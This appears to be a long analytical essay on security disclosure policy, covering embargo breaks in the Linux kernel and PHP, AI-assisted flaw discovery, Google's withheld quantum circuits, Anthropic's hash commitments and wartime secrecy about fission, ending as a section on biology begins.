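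How long a secret lasts also depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 produced different estimates of that rate. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws used in such a collection. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption software OpenSSL. It estimated that someone else found 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20 per cent within 90 days.

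The studies measured different things. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only when somebody made it public, so it missed second finders who kept quiet. The private group may also have kept flaws that were unusually hard to find. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports about products that many people search for flaws, sometimes for rewards. Their figure is a better guide to a 90-day embargo on a browser flaw, and RAND's to a spy agency's collection of exploits.

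Neither study could count people who found a flaw and told nobody. In a recent example, Shubham Shah's research team found a serious flaw in Java by 22 September 2026 but did not report it at the time because it affected few kinds of chip and was awkward to exploit (Shah, 2026, *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*). Other researchers later announced the same flaw. jericho.blog describes a 2009 Microsoft Windows flaw that had at least six independent finders.

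### How AI tools shortened the secret

In May 2026, an embargo on a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, ended five days early. Hyunwoo Kim had reported the flaw, named Dirty Frag, to the kernel's security team. Kernel developers work in public, and a fix appeared in their code while the embargo was still in place. Brad Spengler, a researcher who watches that code and had not been told about the flaw, ended the embargo by linking to the change without comment. His regular readers know that such a link usually means a security fix.

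A researcher using the name _SiCk followed the link, worked out the flaw and wrote an exploit. _SiCk published it on 7 May as Copy Fail 2, naming it after Copy Fail, another recent kernel flaw. For a while people were unsure whether they faced one new flaw or two. Kim also posted the details and a working exploit, reasoning that the embargo was now broken. According to jericho.blog, other kernel flaws in those weeks came out with no coordination.

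Skilled people have read patches in this way for many years, and nothing in jericho.blog's account of Dirty Frag depends on AI. But AI tools let many more people do it, and faster. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) gives a detailed account from August. Anil Madhavapeddy maintains a library for building web servers. A private, AI-generated report described a flaw in the library that could let a stranger read files the server should not share.

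Madhavapeddy asked another AI model to check the code for related flaws. It found several and wrote a working exploit in under a minute. Madhavapeddy then publicly posted a proposed fix for colleagues to review, which would normally take a few days. Within about ten minutes, somebody was probing Madhavapeddy's own website for the flaw.

The ten-minute timing is limited evidence. Automated scanners constantly check websites for this common type of flaw, so some of the probes might have come anyway. They were also only probes. Madhavapeddy's own test is stronger evidence, because an AI model given a rough description of the problem was able to find and exploit it.

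An older experiment supports this. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 study in which Fang and colleagues tested an AI agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87 per cent of them when given their public descriptions, but only one, or 7 per cent, without them. Later models are far more capable and may need less help. jericho.blog reports that the security company Aisle gave eight small, cheap models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic's much larger Mythos model had found, and all eight detected it. But Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, which removed much of the work.

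Hints about where to look have therefore become more dangerous. On 16 October 2026, for example, a researcher told Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the flaw that night using its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt, according to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

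This makes Project Zero's early notices look riskier than they did when Willis defended them in 2025, because they give roughly the same hint that Chainguard received. But attackers hardly need a notice to think of looking for flaws in a product as prominent as PHP. A notice probably reveals more when it names an obscure component.

### How fast attackers now move

The usual measure of attackers' speed is time-to-exploit, the time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. Madhavapeddy reports that the average in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security company Mandiant, was minus 7 days, meaning that the first known attack came on average a week before the patch. The average was about 63 days in 2018–19 and fell below zero in 2024.

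The average can be negative even if attackers usually exploit flaws after the patch. If they exploited four flaws two days after the patch and a fifth 43 days before it, the average would be minus 7 days. The average also leaves out most published flaws, because it includes only those known to have been attacked. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reports that for about 29 per cent of the flaws in its 2025 data, the first evidence of attacks dated from the day of publication or earlier, compared with about 24 per cent in 2024. By this measure, attacks are starting earlier, but the change is more gradual than the average suggests.

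Attackers sometimes try to exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. Madhavapeddy mentions a flaw in the programming tool marimo that attackers first tried to exploit nine hours after the public advisory, although nobody had published a proof of concept. For a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours.

Defenders have not sped up to match attackers. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reports that the first confirmed attack now comes 3 hours after disclosure, down from 10 months five years earlier, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. The 3-hour figure cannot be typical, because the first attacks on marimo and Langflow took longer and still count as fast. But even if attackers needed a month, they would still have most of the 243 days to attack unpatched systems.

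Project Zero waits the extra 30 days on the assumption that attackers learn less from a patch than from a technical write-up. That is still true of attackers who can't work out a flaw from its patch, but AI models can increasingly do this for them. The wait now protects users for less time, and users who install updates promptly gain the most from it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The largest test of an embargo in 2026 involved two related PHP flaws that could let a stranger run programs on someone else's web server. About 70 per cent of websites whose server language is known use PHP, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026).

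PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer had noticed the first of the two problems in 2024, while fixing something else. Nobody had a way to exploit it, and every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking software built on PHP. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays several of PHP's developers, calls the delay a structural failure.

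The rest of the timeline shows what happened once outsiders reported the flaw:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI reports the same underlying fault |
| 24 August | The security firm Wiz reports further ways to exploit it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 16 October | Chainguard hears a rumour and finds the flaw for itself |
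| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details, and Amazon records an exploitation attempt |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks, and PHP moves the release from 22 to 21 October |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 13:40 UTC | PHP releases its patches |
| 25 October | By this date, several experts have found ways to exploit the flaws |
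| 26 October | CISA adds them to its list of exploited flaws |

The patches came out 71 days after Calif's report, well within the usual 90-day deadline. PHP's developers had failed to agree on a fix in about two years on their own, but did so in ten weeks after outsiders showed them a working attack. The Foundation attributes the change to the new evidence of danger and to having paid staff who could set aside all other work. It does not say that a deadline played a part, but its account illustrates why vendors may need outside pressure.

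The dates make the finders look more independent than they were. Calif was working within an OpenAI programme to secure open-source software, so the two companies were examining PHP at the same time by arrangement. Chainguard had been told where to look.

#### How the embargo broke

The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release. That afternoon a user of the forum Hacker News posted their catalogue numbers and wrote that the flaws could let attackers take over servers. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user apologised and had not known about an embargo. The user had wanted to warn people who install PHP updates every four weeks. Other people were leaking the news too, and they could do so without having joined the embargo.

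Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation says that they helped others develop exploits faster. PHP moved the release up by one day, but could not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

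Chainguard released the fix before the new date, which gave attackers about six hours to study it while nearly everyone else lacked it. Lorenc defends the decision by saying that Chainguard had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, that much was already public, and that other security companies in the group had confirmed attacks. Lorenc adds that the builds were free for anyone to use.

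Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that nobody had confirmed a working exploit and the companies had only seen people probing. Lorenc says Chainguard warned the group at once, but Adermann says the PHP team heard nothing.

Much of the argument is about what counts as "exploitation". In its public notice, PHP reserved the right to release early if evidence of active exploitation appeared, but it did not define the term. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, notes that CISA's definition covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. By that definition there was evidence, because Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies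 saw attempts before the patches came out.

Barnes objects, more convincingly, that if probing can end an embargo, no embargo will last, because somebody is always probing. The notice also let PHP's own team decide whether to release early, and that team could judge whether the distributors were ready. Letting each of the close to 100 participants decide for itself would reproduce the unilateralist's curse.

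#### What happened after the release

The early release seems to have done less damage than its critics feared. PHP's security team knew of no working exploit when the patches came out. Volker Dusch, who handled communication for the PHP team, checked screenshots of several supposed exploits and found that the exploits worked only against specially altered copies of the software. Even with the patch public, experts apparently did not find practical attacks until 25 October, although criminals may have found some earlier in secret.

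Reports of successful attacks were confused. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, each reported successful attacks and then retracted the report. Jones (2026) reported on 27 October, in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, that attacks had succeeded. Greig reported the same day that CISA would not say which kind of exploitation it had seen.

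Many PHP users could not benefit from the embargo. The project patched only versions from PHP 8.2 onwards, though the Foundation also helped distributors adapt the fix for older ones. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Hundreds of organisations' websites went offline on 21 October as a precaution. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare had received the details early and could block some attacks on sites that had not updated, a benefit full disclosure would not have provided.

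### Is an embargo still worth keeping?

Valsorda argued in June, four months before the PHP release, that the old bargain no longer made sense. He reasoned that AI models are as good as almost any security researcher, and that both maintainers and attackers can run them. A reporter's insight is therefore no longer scarce, and the reporter's silence does little to hide a flaw from an attacker who can use a model to find it. In his view, maintainers now spend their time working out which of many possible flaws are real, and a stranger's report seldom helps with that.

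PHP's experience supports the last point. Between 1 July and mid-October, its security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were duplicates, wrong or impossible to reproduce. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, stopped accepting security reports for a month. Valsorda at first thought the pause went too far, but a few days later could no longer think of a good argument against it.

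The PHP case fits Valsorda's view of secrecy less well. The attempted attack that Amazon recorded came 67 days after the first report, and there is no public evidence of an earlier one. During those weeks, developers wrote the patches, distributors packaged them, and firewall companies prepared. If attackers had learned of the flaw on 11 August, they would have had more than two months to exploit it before any patch existed. Some attacks could have gone unnoticed, as they did for the flaws that Bilge and Dumitraș studied, but the embargo probably still kept most attackers from exploiting the flaw.

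The flaws also differed in how hard they were to exploit. Madhavapeddy's AI model wrote an exploit in less than a minute, so a long embargo on that flaw would have protected very little. The PHP flaws were hard to exploit reliably, and keeping them secret gave defenders more time. A single deadline for all flaws doesn't account for this difference.

#### The case for shorter embargoes

The software engineer Jeff Kaufman takes a middle position and argues for shorter embargoes. A simple calculation shows the attraction. Suppose that the chance of a second discovery is the same every day. The table takes one rate from RAND's figure of 5.7 per cent a year, and one from the figure of 20 per cent in 90 days that Herr and colleagues found for Android. The last rate is invented, to represent a product that many people search with AI tools:

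| Rate of rediscovery | Within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2017 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Android, 2017 | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| Invented rate for 2026 | 10% | 21% | 50% |

Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 14 hardly changes the risk at RAND's rate but removes most of it at the invented rate. Nobody has published a reliable rate for 2026, and the figures in the table include finders who would report the flaw rather than exploit it.

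A shorter embargo helps only if vendors can finish sooner. If Calif had insisted on 30 days, it would have published the PHP flaws on 10 September, about six weeks before the patches were ready. Vendors of browsers and phones can send updates directly to their users and could probably accept a much shorter deadline. Projects like PHP depend on other organisations to deliver the fix, and would need to speed up that whole process first. Madhavapeddy points out that writing a patch without breaking something else is more work than finding a flaw.

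Maintainers can shorten the dangerous part of an embargo without changing its total length. Dirty Frag and Madhavapeddy's library were both exposed when a fix appeared in public code before users could install it. If developers review a fix privately and publish it together with the finished update, attackers get less of a head start, but fewer people can check the fix.

#### Embargoes as trust

Space Rogue defends embargoes as agreements among people trying to fix a problem before criminals can use it. On 17 November 2026, Space Rogue complained that a security company had published a blog post about a serious flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch. Space Rogue's employer, Semgrep, had received the same advance notice and used the time to prepare protection for its customers.

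Space Rogue, a longtime supporter of full disclosure, accepts that there are good reasons to publish early, such as evidence of active exploitation, a vendor hiding a dangerous flaw, or an agreement that has begun to harm users. But Space Rogue argues that a company that dislikes an embargo should refuse it or negotiate another date before taking the information, rather than accept early access and then publish for attention. Researchers may stop inviting companies that break embargoes this way.

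This threat can influence security companies, which depend on early access. It does not affect an outsider who reads public code, as _SiCk did, or who hears a rumour. Trust can therefore prevent broken promises but not rediscovery, and AI tools have mainly made rediscovery easier.

Red Hat, which distributes Linux, takes a similar position. Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI does not override the need for a process that relies on people and trust. Red Hat has long experience of embargoes and a commercial interest in them, since it is one of the companies that receive fixes early.

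#### The cost of raising the alarm

Shah objects to what researchers say when they make a flaw public. AI tools now find many obscure and complicated flaws, and companies promote them in the mainstream press with catchy names. Security staff then have to give up their weekends for flaws that attackers would struggle to use widely. Shah fears that they will respond more slowly when a flaw really does threaten much of the internet.

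Shah proposes judging whether a flaw deserves an emergency response by how likely it is to lead to mass compromise and how easy it is to exploit. A flaw counts as easy to exploit if an attacker needs only one or two requests, but not if the attacker must send a huge amount of data and hope for luck. Shah thinks the PHP flaws needed patching but were not among the worst of recent years.

That judgement was easier to make in December than on 21 October. PHP's own team had rated the flaws critical, a video of a working attack was circulating, and nobody could know that practical exploits would take several more days. Still, the publicity could have included what the finders knew, such as which set-ups were exposed and how reliably the attack worked. Security staff could have used this to decide which servers to take offline and which could wait for the patch.

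## What happens when a result is announced but its method is kept back?

An announcement can warn people about a danger without explaining how to cause it. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team tried this with an attack on the cryptography behind Bitcoin and much of the internet. The team published how much computing power the attack would require and a mathematical proof that it had a method, but kept the method secret. About two months later, a researcher in France published a method that worked about as well.

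### The attack Google announced

Elliptic-curve cryptography gives each user a private key for signing messages and a public key that lets others check the signatures. An ordinary computer would take far too long to work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do it using Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one. Google's best quantum processor has 105 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

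Web traffic, encrypted messages, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies use elliptic curve cryptography, which will take years to replace, so it matters how large a quantum computer must be to break it. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that it would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the earlier estimate of about 9 million. A fast machine of this size could find a key in about 9 minutes if it did half of the calculation in advance. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might have time to work out the payer's key and redirect the money.

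The improvement came partly from a better circuit, which in quantum computing means a list of operations. Craig Gidney, a member of the team, had found it around the middle of 2025 and expected to publish it, as the team had done with its attacks on RSA, another common system. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that people objected for the first time. They argued that if quantum computers arrived within a few years, some companies would not have switched to safer cryptography, and the details might help attackers more than defenders.

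The team still wanted people to know what resources the attack would require, because anyone who overestimated them might put off switching to a safer system. It could not wait for a fix, as researchers do when they embargo a software flaw, because some bitcoin owners have lost their private keys and can never move their coins. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins may be both dormant and vulnerable.

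Publishing only the estimate also had a drawback, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, and an alarming claim that nobody could check might do damage even if it was false. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the team consulted the US government and chose a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders verify the claim without seeing the circuit. They urged other research teams to do the same.

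### What a zero-knowledge proof shows and hides

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The security company Trail of Bits gives an example in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A program adds two secret numbers and prints 5. The proof shows that the program ran and printed 5, but a reader can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

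Google's secret input was a circuit, and its program was a test of that circuit:

1. The program reads the secret circuit and computes its hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint.
2. It uses the circuit itself to generate 9,024 random test inputs, so the team cannot pick inputs on which a bad circuit happens to work.
3. It runs the circuit on each input, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and operations.
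4. Other software turns the record of this run into a proof that anyone can verify.

Each test asks the circuit to add two points on the elliptic curve, the step in Shor's algorithm that takes the most computation. A circuit that failed on 1 per cent of inputs would have about a 1 in 10<sup>39</sup> chance of passing all 9,024 tests (0.99<sup>9,024</sup>). One that failed on 1 input in 10,000 would pass them all about 40 per cent of the time, but such rare errors hardly matter, because the algorithm needs the right answer only on most inputs.

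With simple arithmetic, readers can work out from this step how many operations the whole attack needs. The version of the circuit with the fewest qubits uses about 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. Looking up stored values adds about 0.2 million. The algorithm repeats the step 28 times, for a total of about 81 million gates, which is within the 90 million that Google announced.

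The proof does not cover the headline figure of 500,000 physical qubits. That figure also depends on assumptions about the hardware, such as its error rate, which readers have to judge for themselves. The proof reveals two facts about the circuit's general design, though Babbush and colleagues thought neither would surprise a specialist.

### A better proof of a worse circuit

About two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that exploited bugs in Google's test program. The bugs let circuits break the rules of quantum computing and kept the program from counting all the resources they used. Google's software accepted the proof, which seemed to beat Google's on every measure, with 1,164 qubits, less than half as many total operations, and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used nearly 6 million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could have run it.

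Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version on 15 April. The bugs made cheating possible but were not evidence that Google had cheated, so they did not affect the scientific claim. But until the correction, anyone who accepted the claim because of the proof was trusting Google's honesty. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs still require trust, though in programming languages, compilers and proof software rather than in a scientist's opinion.

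Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the test program and good instructions for using it. Trail of Bits also argues that a proof cannot replace eventual disclosure, partly because other researchers find it much easier to improve on work they can read.

### The circuits come out anyway

At the start of June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described circuits with about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released the design and code so that others could reproduce the result. This supported Google's estimate better than the proof had, because anyone could now inspect a circuit of about the same size.

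Gidney was not surprised, because the Google team had already published the key technique in October 2025. It appeared in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, a paper by Khattar, Shutty and colleagues about a different quantum algorithm. The technique lets a quantum computer multiply numbers with less memory, and multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of adding points on the curve. According to Gidney, the team knew when it released the proof that a reader of its earlier papers could work out the rest.

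*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open competition then improved on Google's result. More than 100 people took part, working with AI agents and publishing each improvement so that others could build on it. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better. Google's best score was about 3.0 billion. By 26 July the leading entry had reached 1.5 billion, and a later one reached 1.26 billion.

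The competition's task was slightly easier than the one in Shor's algorithm because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. Long and colleagues therefore adapted a leading circuit to the full task, and it still scored about 35 per cent below Google's. They caution that the comparison is inexact because the teams count circuit resources differently.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates per addition | Is the circuit public? |
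|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, adapted | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both the Google paper that withheld the circuits and the paper on the competition that produced better ones.

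### Was the secrecy pointless?

By June, Gidney thought that researchers should simply publish such results, and gave three reasons. One is that announcing a solution and refusing to share it draws people to the problem, an example of the Streisand effect. Gidney says that the competition was a direct consequence of Google's paper. The competition is good evidence that the secret was unlikely to last, but weaker evidence that secrecy made things worse, since a claim that quantum computers could steal bitcoins in nine minutes would have drawn attention even if the paper had included the circuits.

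Gidney also argues that people solve a problem more easily once they know it has a solution. George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Besides showing that a solution existed, Google gave exact numbers of qubits and gates, so rivals knew what to aim for and when they had reached it. But the estimate revealed nearly as much as the proof did, so Google would have had to say nothing to avoid helping rivals. Owners of vulnerable systems would then have gone on planning around a figure nearly 20 times too high.

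Gidney's remaining worry is coercion, because criminals or hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the secret. This case doesn't test that worry, since nobody has a machine that could run the circuits. The danger would be much greater if such machines existed, and publishing the method would remove it.

The case is weaker evidence about secrecy in general than the two-month timetable suggests. Schrottenloher credits the central idea to the Google team's October paper, as do Long and colleagues, and nobody knows how long they would have needed without it. But other researchers were working on similar problems. The Oratomic team posted its own estimates on the same day as Google, and Trail of Bits mentions another group that released the code for a related circuit within days.

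This kind of secret is also unusually easy to rediscover. Anyone can test a proposed circuit on an ordinary computer, so an AI agent can keep trying changes and learn immediately whether each one helped. The secret also needed to last a long time to be useful, because Google's own target for moving to safer cryptography is 2029. A two-month delay would have protected hardly anyone, even if a suitable quantum computer had existed.

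### How physicists kept quiet about fission

Physicists kept some results secret for much longer during the Second World War. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had feared since earlier in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. In such a reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split other nuclei. After learning in January 1939 that neutrons could split uranium, Szilard began asking colleagues to stop publishing on the subject.

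Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how physicists responded to Leo Szilard's call for secrecy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real. Fermi eventually agreed to follow the majority. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was possible or that secrecy would work, but he also cooperated. Leading British physicists cooperated too, as did the editor of *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers.

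Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to withhold its results. Szilard had written to Joliot in February and promised a cable if anything came of the idea, but no cable arrived for weeks, and the group published its first result. When a definite proposal came at the end of March, the French doubted that everyone would keep to it and feared losing credit and funding to rivals. A mistaken American news release also made them think the important facts were already out. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published their estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments. In this example of the unilateralist's curse, one group that thought a bomb was many years away decided for everyone.

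For the next year, physicists withheld papers one at a time. Szilard held back calculations showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding a measurement showing that carbon could help sustain a chain reaction, but he kept the measurement secret after a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to.

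The US government left the matter to the scientists. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a censorship committee in April 1940. In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without noticing its connection to fission, and protests against the publication helped Breit win support. Journal editors began sending papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which cleared the harmless ones for publication and showed the rest only to selected researchers. Breit promised the authors later publication with the original date, so they would not lose credit. The withheld papers came out in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

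Weart thinks the silence may have mattered a great deal. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, since Germany would have needed much more than the right figure to build a bomb. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, because British researchers neglected carbon too.

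The censorship was itself a clue. TIME reported on it while it was in force, and noted that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In 1940 two Soviet physicists published an important discovery about uranium and got no response from the United States. According to a second-hand account on the blog of bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of response helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were building a bomb.

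### Why Anthropic published its attack on HAWK

Secrecy is much less useful when nobody uses the vulnerable system. HAWK was a method for signing messages, meant to withstand quantum computers. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, lists it as a candidate for a future US standard. NIST publishes such candidates so that people can try to break them before anyone depends on them.

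In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes how its AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher. Breaking the smallest version would take about 2<sup>38</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>64</sup>, a reduction by a factor of roughly 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the size of the keys to restore the intended security, and small keys were part of HAWK's appeal.

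Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published the full method on 28 July, with code that demonstrated it. An outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day after confirming the attack themselves.

Publishing the method put no users at risk and let the reviewers check the claim and consider whether other candidates had the same weakness. Anthropic says they do not. Checking can be slow even with full details. On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, and two of its researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

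The HAWK case therefore does not settle what to do about an attack on cryptography that people already use. Anthropic raises that question and leaves it to academia, government and industry. A zero-knowledge proof might not be necessary if such an attack runs on an ordinary computer, because outsiders can choose a key and ask the finder to break it. Google could not offer that demonstration because its attack needs a machine that does not exist.

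### Publishing a fingerprint first

A finder who only wants to prove that they had a result by a certain date can use a simpler tool, a cryptographic commitment. Suppose the researcher with the faulty door lock writes a report, computes its hash and posts the hash online. Readers cannot recover the report from the hash. Once an update for the lock is available, the researcher publishes the report, and anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the one posted earlier. The researcher cannot substitute a different report, because finding another one with the same hash is practically impossible.

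Anthropic used commitments for flaws that Mythos Preview found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in April that over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched. They published 15 hashes of reports and exploits, and promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. They acknowledged that a commitment proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file could even be empty. Until the release, readers have to take the finder's word for how serious a flaw is.

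The practice has since grown into a public ledger, in which Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 commitments on 2 November. At first, an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds an assessment of the flaw's severity after reporting it to the maintainers, and names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so Anthropic cannot quietly drop its mistakes. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. An outsider can be sure only that the hashed file existed by the time someone outside Anthropic saw the hash.

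Google's proof also included a commitment, the hash of the secret circuit. Google could later use the hash to show that it had the circuit in March, while the rest of the proof immediately showed what the circuit could do. For most software flaws, a commitment is enough because the maintainers get the details privately and can check them.

### Which secrets last

The carbon measurement stayed secret for years because few people could make it and it was easy to get wrong. Nearly all the Americans who could have published it also used the same few journals, whose editors agreed to cooperate in wartime. Google's circuits lacked these protections, because anyone with a computer could join the search and no editor could stop the results from appearing online.

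Announcing a result also makes the withheld method easier to rediscover, because it tells outsiders what they are missing. In Commey's terms, it raises the rate at which adversaries find a substitute. The physicists told nobody that carbon worked, so German scientists had no reason to doubt their own measurement. An announcement helps adversaries more when it is precise enough to be useful, as when Google told everyone how good its circuits were because defenders needed the figure. A commitment reveals much less, as long as the finder does not also describe the flaw.

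Other papers can also reveal parts of a method that has been kept back. The Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium because they did not connect it with fission, and Google's team published its multiplication technique because it had another use. Breit's committee tried to prevent this by reading every paper on fission before publication. A single company cannot do that for a whole field, and even its own researchers may publish the important part before anyone decides to keep it secret.

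Keeping the details of a software flaw secret for two months would be useful if the maintainer could write a patch in that time. But on 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported. The hashes revealed nothing about the rest, but they could not stop someone else with a capable AI model from finding them.

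## How do biologists decide what to leave out of a paper?

Biology seldom has anything like a software patch, so a publication deadline would do little to speed up a fix. If researchers find a change that would help a flu virus spread between people, a vaccine may take years or never arrive. Biologists therefore argue less about when to publish than about which details to print, who should see the rest, and whether to do the experiment at all.

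### Who can step in, and when

Several groups can change or stop a dangerous paper, each at its own stage:

| Stage | Who reviews the work | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The authors and their institution | Redesign or drop the experiment |
| Funding | The funder, with outside experts for the riskiest projects | Refuse the money or attach conditions |
| Research | The authors and their institution | Stop work and tell the funder |
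| Submission | Journal editors and referees | Ask for cuts, or reject the paper |
| Submission | A government advisory board, if officials ask it | Recommend printing all, part or none of the paper |

Reviewers can prevent the most harm early in a project, when they have the least information. Some researchers object to rules about what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, since they would not need the experiment if they knew the result. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether anyone should have started it.

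Journal editors know exactly what they are judging, but by the time they see a paper, colleagues, referees and conference audiences may also know what it contains. Authors rejected by one journal can submit to another, so the unilateralist's curse applies, because it takes only one journal to publish the paper. Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute over a paper can itself create an attention hazard by drawing notice to the dangerous information.

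In the United States, the advisory board is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on legitimate research that others could misuse. It has no legal power over publication. Its founders meant it to advise on difficult cases as they arose. But according to work that Atanda and colleagues cite, officials have rarely consulted it, and it has not given such advice since a 2012 dispute over bird flu.

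### Bird flu: a redaction that nobody could run

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that a team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. H5N1 seldom infected people and did not spread reliably among them, but between 2003 and early 2018 it killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections.

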